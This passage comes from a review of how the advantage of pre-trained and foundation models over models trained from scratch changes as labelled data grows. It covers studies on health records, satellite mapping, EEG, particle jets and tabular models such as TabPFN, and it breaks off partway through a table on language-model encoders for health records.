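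Wornow and colleagues tested eleven values of k from 1 to 128, training on k positive and k negative examples each time. They drew another k of each for choosing settings, so the total is 4k labels, or 512 when k = 128. They also trained both models on all the available data.

The pre-trained model was ahead on average in every group of tasks up to k = 64. In three of the four groups, its lead was largest between k = 8 and k = 128 and smaller with all the data. With a single example of each kind, neither model learned much, so the gap between them was small, as it was with ten labels in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.

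On new diagnoses, the trees overtook the pre-trained model above k = 64. Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons. Learning to predict the next entry in a record may be poor preparation for predicting what will happen within a year. And if a few entries point strongly to a disease, a simple model can pick them out once it has enough examples. A third possible reason is that the network was frozen, which can make scores plateau. Wornow and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether freezing contributed.

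The data for this crossover are also limited. The training set has only 62 positive examples of coeliac disease, so Wornow and colleagues stopped at k = 64 for that disease. The average at k = 128 therefore covers five diseases instead of six. The training set has 104 positive examples of lupus, so some of the 128 positive examples used at k = 128 are repeats. In the test set, only 13 patients were later diagnosed with coeliac disease.

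### Satellite images

In *PANGAEA*, Marsocci, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared 12 foundation models for satellite and aerial images on 11 datasets, with tasks such as mapping floods, crops and damaged buildings. They froze each model and trained a decoder, a smaller network that turns the model's outputs into a map. They also trained two baselines from scratch, a convolutional network called UNet and a vision transformer. They repeated the training with 100%, 50% and 10% of the labels.

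UNet came first or second on six datasets with all the labels, four with half of them and two with a tenth. CROMA, one of the foundation models, did so on two datasets with all the labels, four with half and six with a tenth. These counts come from rankings of 14 models and don't show how large the differences were, so the reversal may be less clean than it looks.

The pattern is weaker when CROMA is compared directly with UNet. CROMA was ahead on three of the 11 datasets with all the labels, five with half and six with a tenth. Going from all the labels to a tenth, the gap moved in CROMA's favour on six datasets and in UNet's favour on the other five. The score here measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. On a map of crop types, CROMA's lead grew from 1.8 points to 22.9 as labels became scarce. On a land-cover dataset called Five Billion Pixels, UNet's lead grew from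 8.6 points to 15.2. The transformer trained from scratch, which should have suffered most from losing labels, was in the top two on two datasets with all the labels and on three with a tenth.

Some of the scores are hard to explain by the number of labels. SpectralGPT, another foundation model, scored 80.5 at mapping burn scars with all the labels, 76.4 with half and 83.4 with a tenth. On a dataset of small farms, CROMA scored 25.7 with all the labels and 38.5 with a tenth. Marsocci and colleagues trained every decoder with the same settings and for the same number of passes through the data, however many labels it had, and those settings may suit some amounts of labelled data better than others.

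In *Generalizability of Foundation Models*, the most recent of these experiments, Mammadov, Walther and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise cocoa farms in satellite images of West Africa. Companies need maps of these farms because a European Union regulation bars imports of cocoa grown on land cleared of forest after 2020, but the farms look much like forest from above. One of the networks, GCHM, had already learned to estimate tree height worldwide. The researchers trained it both from those weights and from random ones, so only the starting point differed.

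Pre-training made no real difference in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, where there were about 3.6 million labelled image patches. The models were scored on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the cocoa and most of what it marks as cocoa is correct. In Côte d'Ivoire, GCHM scored 85.3% with pre-training and 85.9% without, and in Ghana it scored 95.8% and 95.7%. The pre-trained version was ahead early in training, but the version without pre-training overtook it on the validation data after about 60 passes through the training data.

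In Nigeria, where the data contain 825 cocoa samples, including those set aside for testing, the pre-trained network scored 91.3% and the one with random weights 72.7%. The gain was thus 18.6 points with few labels and roughly zero with many. However, Mammadov and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels within one country, so other differences between the countries could contribute. The training labels in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana came from a map produced by an earlier model, while those in Nigeria came mostly from field data, manual annotation and a map of undisturbed forest.

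A GCHM could also get most of this benefit without pre-training on tree height. When it started from random weights and trained on the Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana labels before the Nigerian ones, it scored 89.7%, almost as much as the pre-trained network. Pre-training made the network much more accurate when it had some Nigerian labels, but no model did well without any. The best was a convolutional network with no pre-training, at 61.0%, and GCHM scored 51.5%.

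### Which studies isolate the effect of pre-training

In every study that included a baseline trained from scratch, the gain from pre-training was smaller at the largest label budget than at its peak, at least on average. The studies differ widely in how many labels the baseline needed to catch up, and only some used the same architecture for both models.

| Study | Same architecture? | Labels at which the baseline caught up |
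|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes | Between 3,500 and 10,000 photographs |
| Zoph and colleagues | Yes | Between 24,000 and 59,000 photographs |
| Trinh and colleagues | Yes | About 1.2 million photographs |
| Newell and Deng | Yes | Varied, but usually before accuracy levelled off |
| Mammadov and colleagues (GCHM) | Yes | Somewhere between the Nigerian budget and 3.6 million patches |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Not within 6 million reviews |
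| Wornow and colleagues | No | Above 64 per class on new diagnoses |
| Marsocci and colleagues | No | Varied, and on some datasets never |

In the studies with matching architectures, all of which used images, the gain from pre-training was close to zero or slightly negative at the largest budget. The clearest evidence of this kind for text is the Python experiment by Hernandez and colleagues. When the architectures differ, the pre-trained model may keep its lead at the largest budget because its network is better, or lose it only because the baseline suits the task.

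Comparing the same architecture with and without pre-training isolates the effect of pre-training, but it can exaggerate how much a team would gain from using a pre-trained model. CROMA, which Mammadov and colleagues also tested in Nigeria, scored 95.0% with pre-training and at most 18.3% from random weights, a gain of at least 76.7 points. But nobody with so few labels would train a network like CROMA from scratch. The best network trained only on the Nigerian labels, GCHM, scored 72.7%, which was 22.3 points below pre-trained CROMA.

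## When does the gain stay the same or grow with more labels?

The largest recent comparison of pre-trained and scratch-trained networks found that pre-training helps more as labelled data grows. Chen and colleagues published it in September 2026 as part of EEG-Arena, a benchmark whose tasks include recognising sleep stages, detecting seizures and identifying which hand a person is imagining moving. For ten EEG foundation models, they compared full fine-tuning with training the same architecture from scratch, using 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels.

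The pre-trained networks were ahead by 0.4 points on average with 2% of the labels and by 8.2 points with all of them. With 25% of the labels or more, all ten models gained from pre-training. The scores are balanced accuracy for two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50%, and F1 averaged over the classes for the other tasks.

Only the starting weights differ, so the comparison isolates pre-training as cleanly as the object-detection experiments of He and colleagues, and it covers more models and tasks. The lead also lasted as training went on. With all the labels, eight of the ten models were ahead after one pass through the training data, and all ten were ahead at the end.

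Chen and colleagues also think the early lead suggests that pre-trained models can do better when labels are limited. But they measured that lead while training on all the labels, so it shows that pre-trained networks learn faster, not that they need fewer labels. The 0.4-point result is the direct evidence about scarce labels.

More pre-training data helped too. Chen and colleagues pre-trained one architecture, REVE-base, on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG. After fine-tuning, the largest amount beat the smallest by 6.7 points when the test recordings came from the same people as the training recordings, and by 4.2 points when they came from new people. This test used only the full label sets, so it cannot show whether the extra hours would have helped less with fewer labels.

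### Particle jets

An experiment in particle physics did vary both quantities. Colliders produce jets, which are sprays of particles, and physicists want to separate the jets that come from top quarks from ordinary ones. Simulators can produce labelled jets in huge numbers. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) pre-trained networks on up to 100 million simulated jets, then fine-tuned them on between 1,000 and 1.2 million labelled jets from a different dataset. They used seven combinations of three pre-training tasks: classifying jets by type, generating new jets, and filling in masked particles.

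Their main score is background rejection. They set each network's threshold so that it keeps 30% of the top jets, then divide the total number of ordinary jets by the number it wrongly accepts. A rejection of 1,000 means that the network wrongly accepts one ordinary jet in 1,000.

The amount of pre-training data was varied only for the smallest network, which has about 100,000 weights. With 1.2 million labels, each tenfold increase in pre-training data raised rejection by 182.5, averaged over the seven kinds of pre-training. With 10,000 labels, it raised rejection by only 1.4, but this average combines opposite trends. Rejection kept improving with more data when the network was pre-trained to fill in masked particles, but when it was pre-trained to name the jet type, rejection peaked at 796 with 10 million pre-training jets and fell to 331 with 100 million.

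Pre-training still helped with 10,000 labels. A network trained from scratch reached a rejection of only 75, and pre-training on 100,000 jets raised it to 602. Most of the gain available with that many labels came from a small amount of pre-training, and more pre-training helped only when labels were plentiful. Elsharkawy and colleagues warn that larger networks may behave differently.

They report scores with and without pre-training at every label budget for their largest network, which has 51 million weights. The table shows the results when the pre-training task was naming the jet type. The last column is the test loss of the model trained from scratch minus that of the pre-trained model.

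| Labelled jets | Rejection, scratch | Rejection, pre-trained | Gain | Ratio | Gap in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 | 662 | 588 | 8.9 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 219 | 1,121 | 902 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 807 | 2,038 | 1,231 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| 1.2 million | 1,589 | 3,074 | 1,485 | 1.9 | 0.002 |

Whether the gain grows depends on how it is measured. In background rejection, the gain from pre-training is two and a half times as large with 1.2 million labels as with 1,000. But rejection is the inverse of an error rate, so as that rate approaches zero, small reductions in it produce large increases in rejection. Pre-training cuts the share of ordinary jets that get through from 1.35% to 0.15% with 1,000 labels, and from 0.063% to 0.033% with 1.2 million. Measured by that share, the gain shrinks by a factor of 40, and the gap in loss shrinks too. By interpolation, the model trained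 from scratch needs around 60,000 labels to match the pre-trained one at 1,000, and around 300,000 to match it at 10,000. The label multiplier therefore falls from about 60 to about 30, while the number of labels saved rises.

The large network was also a poor choice for training from scratch. With 1.2 million labels, the medium-sized network (7 million weights) reached a rejection of 2,091 from random weights, while the large network reached 1,589. The gain of the large pre-trained network over the best scratch network of any size at each label budget is 588, 752, 1,142 and then 983. It grows up to 100,000 labels and then falls, even in background rejection.

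The usual pattern held on a second task, generating realistic jets, where extra data improved the medium-sized network trained from scratch more than its pre-trained versions.

### Satellite features and mould colonies

Two other studies report leads that persist or grow with more labels, but neither includes a model trained from scratch for comparison. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that summarises a year of satellite and other data about each ten-metre square of land in 64 bytes. The team tested these summaries on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops and estimating evaporation, by keeping the summaries frozen and fitting small classifiers or regressions to them. Compared with the next-best set of features, the summaries reduced the error by about 4% with one label per class, 10% with ten, and 24% with the largest number of labels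 tested.

That largest budget was small, ranging from 49 to 300 labels per class, because Brown and colleagues wanted to imitate realistic mapping projects and kept the rest of each dataset for testing. The percentages are relative reductions in error. For detecting changes in land cover, for example, the error fell from 28.0% to 21.6%, a reduction of about 23%.

The study compared the model with the best alternative on each task. The alternatives included other foundation models, features that experts designed by hand, and simple controls such as geographical coordinates. The study therefore measures the advantage of one set of features over another, not the advantage of pre-training over no pre-training.

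Such a lead can last because a linear model on frozen features levels off at an error set by what the features leave out, as in the calculation by Njaradi and colleagues. When labels are very scarce, the classifiers on both sets of features are badly estimated, which can hide the difference between the features. As labels accumulate, this estimation error disappears and the difference in what the features capture remains.

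Pichler, Keuper and Copping (2025), in *Assessing Foundation Models for Mold Colony Detection with Limited Training Data*, trained networks to count mould colonies in photographs of laboratory dishes, a step in checking indoor air quality. Two of the networks, RF-DETR and YOLOv9, learned from boxes drawn around the colonies at all three label budgets. RF-DETR is built on a vision foundation model. YOLOv9 is a conventional detector, but it was also pre-trained, on the COCO photographs. The table shows the percentage of 500 test dishes on which each network came within 10% of the correct count.

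| Training images | YOLOv9 | RF-DETR | Gap (points) | Reduction in miscounted dishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.7 | 51.6 | 26.0 | 35% |
| 150 | 38.4 | 69.0 | 30.6 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 73.0 | 84.4 | 11.4 | 42% |

RF-DETR still leads YOLOv9 at 4,000 images, but by less than at 150, where its lead peaks. Measured as a relative reduction in errors, the lead hardly shrinks. By interpolation, YOLOv9 needs roughly 500 images to match RF-DETR's score at 25 and roughly 2,700 to match its score at 150. Both are around 20 times as many images as RF-DETR needs, as with model B in the worked example. This is a rough estimate because it uses only three training-set sizes.

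The metric matters here too. On average precision, which depends on how accurately boxes are placed, the two detectors were about level at 25 and 150 images, and YOLOv9 was ahead by 59.9 to 51.7 at 4,000. RF-DETR has more than twice as many weights as YOLOv9, so pre-training is only one of several possible causes of its lead in counting.

### When every model starts near chance

EEG-Arena is therefore the strongest evidence for a growing gain, possibly because no model could do much better than chance with 2% of the labels. Two networks that are both close to guessing must have similar scores, so the gain can grow with more labels even if pre-training always has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by a fixed factor.

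A simple classifier shows this. Suppose two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, with centres two standard deviations apart. The classifier estimates each centre from n labelled examples per class and assigns new points to the nearer one. If it uses p inputs, its accuracy is roughly

Φ(1/√(1 + p/(2n)))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the scratch baseline has to use 1,000 inputs, while pre-training has picked out the 100 that matter.

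| Labels per class | Scratch accuracy | Pre-trained accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 57.8% | 5 |
| 20 | 57.8% | 70.4% | 13 |
| 200 | 70.4% | 81.4% | 11 |
| 2,000 | 81.4% | 83.8% | 2 |
| 20,000 | 83.8% | 84.1% | 0.3 |

The pre-trained classifier always matches a scratch classifier with ten times as many labels, because accuracy depends only on p/n. But the gain from pre-training rises and then falls as labels are added. A researcher who tested only up to 20 labels per class would conclude that the gain grows with more labels, while one who started at 200 would conclude that it shrinks.

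Real experiments have produced the same hump. The learned prior of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues helped more at 100 labels than at 10, and the lead of the medical-records model in EHRSHOT usually peaked at intermediate budgets. EEG-Arena's results could be the left side of such a hump, because some of its tasks are so hard that networks stay near chance even with all the labels. One such task is to tell from a person's EEG whether they are listening to a speaker on the left or the right. When the test recordings came from people outside the training data, almost all the conventional networks scored between 48% and 52%.

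On this account, even 100% of the labels is too few for the gain to start shrinking. This is hard to judge from percentages, because 2% of the labels may be a few dozen examples in a small dataset and thousands in a large one, and Chen and colleagues average over both. The total number of labelled segments also overstates how much there is to learn from, because segments from the same person resemble one another. Tang and colleagues found that labels from one person are of limited use for decoding another's brain activity.

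Starting near chance probably can't explain the whole rise. In the simple classifier, the gain grows at most in proportion to √n, so fifty times as many labels would multiply it by no more than about seven. In EEG-Arena it grew about twentyfold. But the average gain with 2% of the labels was only 0.4 points, so a small error in it would change the ratio a lot. If the true gain were 1.2 points, the rise would be about sevenfold.

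### Too few labels to steer fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that pre-training gives a network general knowledge of EEG, but that the network needs enough labels to adapt that knowledge to a particular task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and with only a few dozen examples it may change them in ways that have little to do with the task.

Something similar happened in the aircraft experiment by Harvey and colleagues, where a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights helped with ten labels per kind of aircraft but not with fifty. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently lost some of the benefit of pre-training, but only while labels were scarce.

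The REVE-base experiment gives some indirect support. After pre-training on more hours of EEG, fine-tuning changed the weights less but the network's outputs more. The early layers stayed much the same, while the middle and final layers reorganised. Reorganising these later layers plausibly takes a fair number of labels, but Chen and colleagues did not repeat the measurements with fewer labels.

Their explanation also has to account for the image experiments, where full fine-tuning helped most when labels were scarce. The results may differ because pre-training matched the task more closely there. Photographs of everyday objects resemble those in ImageNet, whereas learning to fill in gaps in EEG recordings doesn't specifically train a model to pick out the faint signals that distinguish an imagined left hand from a right one. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

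The length of training could produce the same pattern. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a network trained on 2% of the labels gets only a fiftieth as many training steps as one trained on all of them, and may stop before fine-tuning has had much effect. Elsharkawy and colleagues avoided this by allowing the same number of steps at every label budget, with early stopping, and their gain in background rejection still grew with more labels.

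### Scratch models that never learn

The gain can also grow because the scratch baseline does not improve with more labels. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) report an extreme case in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They trained language models on ten text-classification datasets, starting either from random weights or from one of two kinds of pre-training. One kind used a standard large collection of books and Wikipedia articles. The other, which they call self-pretraining, used only the text of the downstream training set. They then fine-tuned on the same examples with the labels.

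On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, a small model called ELECTRA scored 50.0% from random weights, no better than a coin toss. It scored 97.5% after self-pretraining and 97.3% after ordinary pre-training. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, a larger model, RoBERTa-base, scored 31.8% from random weights and 75.1% after self-pretraining. Self-pretraining added no labels or text, so the models trained from random weights already had enough of both but failed to learn from the labels alone.

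If a model trained from scratch stays at chance as labels are added, the gain from pre-training follows the pre-trained model's learning curve, which normally rises. The advantage of a prior washes out only if a learner without it approaches the right answer as data accumulate, which does not happen here.

Averaged over the ten datasets, self-pretraining gave ELECTRA 103.7% of the improvement from ordinary pre-training, and it did better on seven of them. It used 10 to 500 times less text than the books and Wikipedia articles used for ordinary pre-training. Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the self-supervised task itself, and that researchers may have overestimated the importance of extra data. The advantage of outside data was clearer on harder tasks. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, ELECTRA scored 15.8 from random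 weights, 63.0 after self-pretraining and 76.0 after ordinary pre-training.

These results look very different from those of Trinh and colleagues, who also pre-trained on the downstream data without labels but found that the gain almost vanished when they used all of ImageNet's labels. The most likely reason is that ResNet-50 learns ImageNet well from scratch, so pre-training on the same images adds little, whereas the transformers that Krishna and colleagues used sometimes did not learn at all from scratch. Most of the EEG models are transformers too.

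Krishna and colleagues also split four datasets into random halves, pre-trained a model on each half and fine-tuned each model on each half separately. On a set of paired questions from online forums, one model scored about 88.5% and the other about 84.5%, whichever half supplied the labels. Since both halves are random samples of the same data, the difference probably comes from chance variation between pre-training runs. If so, an experiment with a single run per budget could show a gain or loss of several points by chance.

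The gain might also grow with self-pretraining, where a model pre-trains on the downstream data, because a larger downstream dataset provides more pre-training data as well as more labels. Krishna and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels, so their results can't show whether this happens. It is unlikely to explain the EEG-Arena results, because the number of recordings the models had seen in pre-training did not change with the label budget. Chen and colleagues also exclude a model's results from their overall comparisons if its pre-training data overlap with the downstream dataset.

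A failing baseline can't fully explain the EEG-Arena result either. In a separate comparison using all the labels, the pre-trained models generally ranked above 25 baselines of other designs, many of them small networks built specially for EEG, so their advantage there is real. But the rankings don't show whether the advantage over the best conventional network is close to 8.2 points, or how it changes with the number of labels.

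### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing results could settle some of this. Chen and colleagues ran both linear probes and full fine-tuning at the reduced label budgets, but their headline analysis covers only fine-tuning. They could add the probe results to that analysis, sort the gains by number of labels instead of percentage, and leave out tasks on which every model is near chance.

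A fuller test would need a task with abundant labels, such as sleep staging. Specialists label each 30-second segment of a recording, so an eight-hour night provides 960 labels. Researchers would increase the number of labels by a constant factor at each step, from a few per class to hundreds of thousands, and draw several random sets of people each time. At every step they would compare a fine-tuned network, one fine-tuned with a penalty for moving away from its pre-trained weights, a linear probe, the same architecture trained from scratch with its own settings until it stops improving, a small conventional network, and a network pre-trained only on the downstream recordings. They would report label multipliers as well as gains.

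| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| All models start near chance | The gain is small at first, but the label multiplier is already large |
| The full dataset is still small | The gain peaks and then shrinks beyond the sizes in EEG-Arena |
| Too few labels to steer fine-tuning | The probe or the penalised network beats ordinary fine-tuning at small budgets, and by less as labels accumulate |
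| The scratch baseline fails to learn | The gain stops growing once the baseline has its own settings or a simpler design |
| The self-supervised exercise matters more than the extra data | The network that pre-trained only on downstream recordings matches the foundation model |

More than one of these explanations could be true. In the jet results, for example, the scale magnifies late improvements and the large network trains badly from scratch. If the gain kept growing against a well-tuned baseline, and the multiplier rose too, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training acts as a prior worth a fixed number of observations.

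## Does the same hold when labelled examples go into the prompt?

In the experiments so far, adapting a pre-trained model meant using the labels to train either its weights or a classifier on its outputs. In-context learning skips this training and leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts the labelled examples and a new case into the model's input, and the model outputs a prediction for that case.

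The clearest tests of in-context learning use models for tables, such as spreadsheets of loans or patients, rather than language models. The developers of table models choose the prior themselves, and real tables range from a hundred rows to more than a million. Each labelled row is one example, so the label budget n is the number of labelled rows.

### Training a network to apply Bayes' rule

To predict the label y of a new row x from labelled rows D, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all hypotheses φ, weighting each by its posterior probability:

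p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

This average is called the posterior predictive distribution, and for most realistic priors nobody can compute it exactly. Müller and colleagues showed in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a network can learn to approximate it for any prior from which one can draw samples. They call such a network a prior-data fitted network. Its training repeats one loop:

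1. Draw a hypothesis φ from the prior.
2. Use φ to generate a synthetic table of inputs and labels.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. The other rows serve as D.
4. Give the network D and the inputs of the hidden rows. For each hidden row, it outputs a probability for every possible label.
5. Take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label as the loss, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
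6. Discard the table and start again with a new hypothesis.

A coin example shows why this works. Suppose that under the prior, half of all coins are fair and half land heads 75% of the time. If we simulate many coins, toss each four times, and keep only the sequences that begin with three heads, about 77% of the remaining coins are biased, so the fourth toss lands heads in 69% of the sequences. A network that learns to predict the fourth toss will therefore output 69% after three heads, which is the Bayesian answer, although nobody applied Bayes' rule to get it.

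For a given D and x, the expected loss is a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior predictive distribution and the network's output, so it is lowest when the two are identical. Developers have to do this training only once for each prior, as *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) points out.

The first such network built for tables, *TabPFN* (2022), handled up to 1,000 rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) raised the limit to 10,000 with a version usually called TabPFN v2. In this version, each hypothesis is a random causal graph. The program feeds random noise into the graph's starting points and passes it along the edges. Each edge applies a small neural network, a decision tree or some other function, and adds more noise. The program then picks some points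 of the graph as the table's columns and another as the label. The network trained on about 100 million of these tables and no real ones.

The prior here is explicit, unlike in fine-tuning, so the theory of wash-out should apply as long as the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution well.

### How the lead changes with the number of rows

Boosted decision trees were the strongest methods for tables for two decades. Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN v2 with CatBoost, a popular implementation of these trees, on 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the AUROC on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752. After tuning, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822.

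*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a second comparison, supports this. The team, which included two of TabPFN v2's developers, examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks. They tried 200 random settings for each conventional model and combined the best ones into an ensemble. TabPFN v2 still won by a large margin on the 33 datasets within its size limits.

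Neither study varied the number of rows within a dataset. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did so in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, cutting lending datasets to different sizes. They tested models including CatBoost and TabPFN-3 (released in May 2026) on two tasks. The models predicted which borrowers would default, scored by AUROC, and how much of a defaulted loan the lender would lose, scored by R², the share of the variation in losses that a model explains.

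| Task | Loans | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (AUROC) | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.023 |
| Default (AUROC) | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.009 |
| Loss (R²) | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| Loss (R²) | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.026 |

The gain shrinks on both tasks, by a factor of 2.6 on defaults and 4.8 on losses. A constant label multiplier, as in model B of the worked example, would divide the gain by about six over a similar range. So the gain fades no faster than model B's, and much more slowly than that of a prior equivalent to a fixed number of rows. This is plausible for a prior over very flexible functions. In Freedman's model with infinitely many means, the data likewise never determined everything.

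CatBoost needs roughly 2,300 loans to predict default as well as TabPFN-3 does with 750, and roughly 900 to predict losses as well as TabPFN-3 does with 130, which gives multipliers of about 3 and 7. These figures are interpolated on a logarithmic scale, and both multipliers are probably too high because learning curves usually rise fastest at the start. CatBoost never reaches TabPFN-3's score at the largest sizes, so the multiplier can't be measured there.

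How much a model can learn from a table depends on more than the number of rows. A table with thousands of loans but only a handful of defaults behaves like a small one. When Baesens and colleagues lowered the share of defaulting borrowers from 15% to 0.25%, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.01 to 0.035.

A higher AUROC also does not mean that the predicted probabilities are right, because AUROC depends only on their order. On the full datasets, TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 cases, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while plain logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank that used TabPFN-3's probabilities to decide how much money to set aside for losses would set aside too little, though the error would not matter if it only ranked applicants.

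### Where conventional models overtake

The largest test across table sizes is BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare three tabular foundation models with eight conventional ones, including boosted trees and neural networks trained from scratch. The foundation models did best on tables with up to 10,000 rows and stayed competitive up to 100,000. Above that, tuned conventional models clearly beat them.

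Large tables often differ from small ones in ways other than size, so Purucker and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the rank of the best foundation model from several properties of each dataset. The only two properties that mattered were having more than 100,000 rows and having a grouped test, in which the test rows come from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that do not appear in the training rows. Several of these researchers build tabular foundation models, so they had no obvious reason to make such models look bad.

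Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company that develops TabPFN, gives a more favourable result. On 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had eight hours of tuning. But that test compared it mainly with boosted trees and one other foundation model, on datasets with at most 200 columns. BeyondArena also includes tuned neural networks, which are strong on large tables, and TabPFN-3 fell far behind on its 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows.

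This is still largely true of newer models. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September release ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned ensembles of neural networks are still best on large tables. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a November release that ranks first on eight benchmarks. On TabArena, where tables have at most 150,000 rows, it leads the best conventional models by more than 300 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on pairwise wins, so it should win at least 85% of comparisons with them. Yet on the BeyondArena datasets with more than 100,000 training rows, its largest version ranks ninth, behind seven tuned conventional models and TabPFN-3.5.

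As of late 2026, the crossover lies at around 100,000 rows. The figure is approximate because 100,000 is where BeyondArena divides its medium tables from its large ones, and the curves may cross earlier or later on any particular dataset. On grouped data, conventional models can win with fewer rows. Elo also doesn't show the size of the performance gap, since it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

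The crossover also applies only to foundation models with frozen weights. Purucker and colleagues tuned the conventional models but did not fine-tune the foundation models, which might do better on large tables if their weights could change. The protocol favours in-context learning in one respect, because a conventional model has to hold back some labels to choose its settings, whereas a foundation model can use every labelled row as context.

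### Why the lead turns into a deficit

The foundation models fall behind either because the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution badly on large tables or because its prior does not suit the data. Wash-out of the prior cannot explain the gap, since it alone would leave the two kinds of model performing equally well.

Qu and colleagues provide evidence for the first explanation. They trained Kumo Tabular in three stages, on tables of 1,024 rows, then up to about 10,000 rows, and finally up to 60,000. On BeyondArena datasets with up to about 1,000 training rows, the largest model performed about as well after the first stage as the finished version did. After the second stage, this held for datasets of up to about 10,000 rows. Each stage therefore helped mainly on tables longer than those used in earlier stages. The loss in step 5 rewards good predictions only at the table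 sizes that occur in training, so the network may not make full use of 500,000 rows if it was trained on at most 60,000. By default, the released model averages several predictions, and on tables with more than 200,000 rows it bases each one on a random sample of 200,000.

Longer training tables would help, but once a table is long, the time needed to process it grows with the square of its number of rows.

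The second explanation, an unsuitable prior, has become more complicated since October 2026. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that the usual training loop does not generally aim at the formula above. The standard theory, which Nagler set out in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), assumes that the prior is separable. This means that the way the inputs are distributed carries no information about how the labels depend on them. But in priors like TabPFN's, one random graph generates both. What the network learns is then

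p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D, x) dφ

where the new row's own inputs, x, help to decide which hypotheses are likely.

Suppose a prior contains two kinds of table. In the first kind, 20% of rows are positive and column A is usually low. In the second, 80% are positive and column A is usually high. Within each kind, column A is unrelated to the label. If the labelled rows fit both kinds equally well, the separable formula gives every new row a 50% chance of being positive. But if the new row has a high value in column A, which is three times as common in the second kind, the network will predict 65%, because the row itself is evidence about which kind of table it comes from.

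Kobialka and colleagues confirmed this with a prior simple enough for them to compute both answers exactly. With two labelled examples, a network trained in the standard way matched the second formula, while a network whose training removed the link between the new row and the hypothesis matched the first.

The difference between the two formulas normally vanishes as labelled rows accumulate, like the influence of an ordinary prior. But the formulas can converge on a poor answer if no hypothesis in the prior matches the real data. The posterior then settles on the hypothesis that best describes inputs and labels together, which may predict the labels worse than another hypothesis in the same prior. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large and that more rows do not fix it. This is worse than the coin prior that excluded values above 60%, which still led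 to the best value it allowed. The proof does not establish how often such cases occur in real tables.

The same link also makes unlabelled rows useful, because they also give evidence about the kind of table. Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to use extra unlabelled rows, and it was more accurate than a matched network that could not use them. Counting only labels therefore leaves out some of the data such a network learns from, and the researchers call for explicit rules on unlabelled data in tests.

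### Language models

Some researchers have interpreted in-context learning as Bayesian too, although nobody chooses a language model's prior in this way. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie and colleagues assume that each pre-training document is generated from a hidden concept, such as a topic and a format. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model infers the concept they share and applies it to the new case. For an idealised model of text, Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions approach the best possible ones as examples are added.

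For years, prompts had room for only a few examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested a model that accepts very long inputs by giving it hundreds or thousands. The model improved on a wide range of tasks, and with enough examples it could overcome biases from pre-training, as a Bayesian's prior gives way to data. Prompting with many examples also performed about as well as fine-tuning. But prompts have a fixed capacity. A million tokens hold 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and the model has to process them again for every new question unless the developer stores the intermediate results. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so it is the natural choice for a team with 100,000 labels.

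A developer can also use a language model without putting any labelled examples in the prompt. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) did this for the 15 prediction tasks of EHRSHOT in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*. They turned each patient's record into a plain list of diagnoses, test results and treatments, and passed it to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose language model, with an instruction that named the task. They then trained a logistic regression on the model's outputs, which makes this a linear probe. The table gives the number of tasks on which the language model was significantly better than, level with, or significantly worse than each of two alternatives.

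| Compared with | 8 examples per class | 64 per class | All labels |
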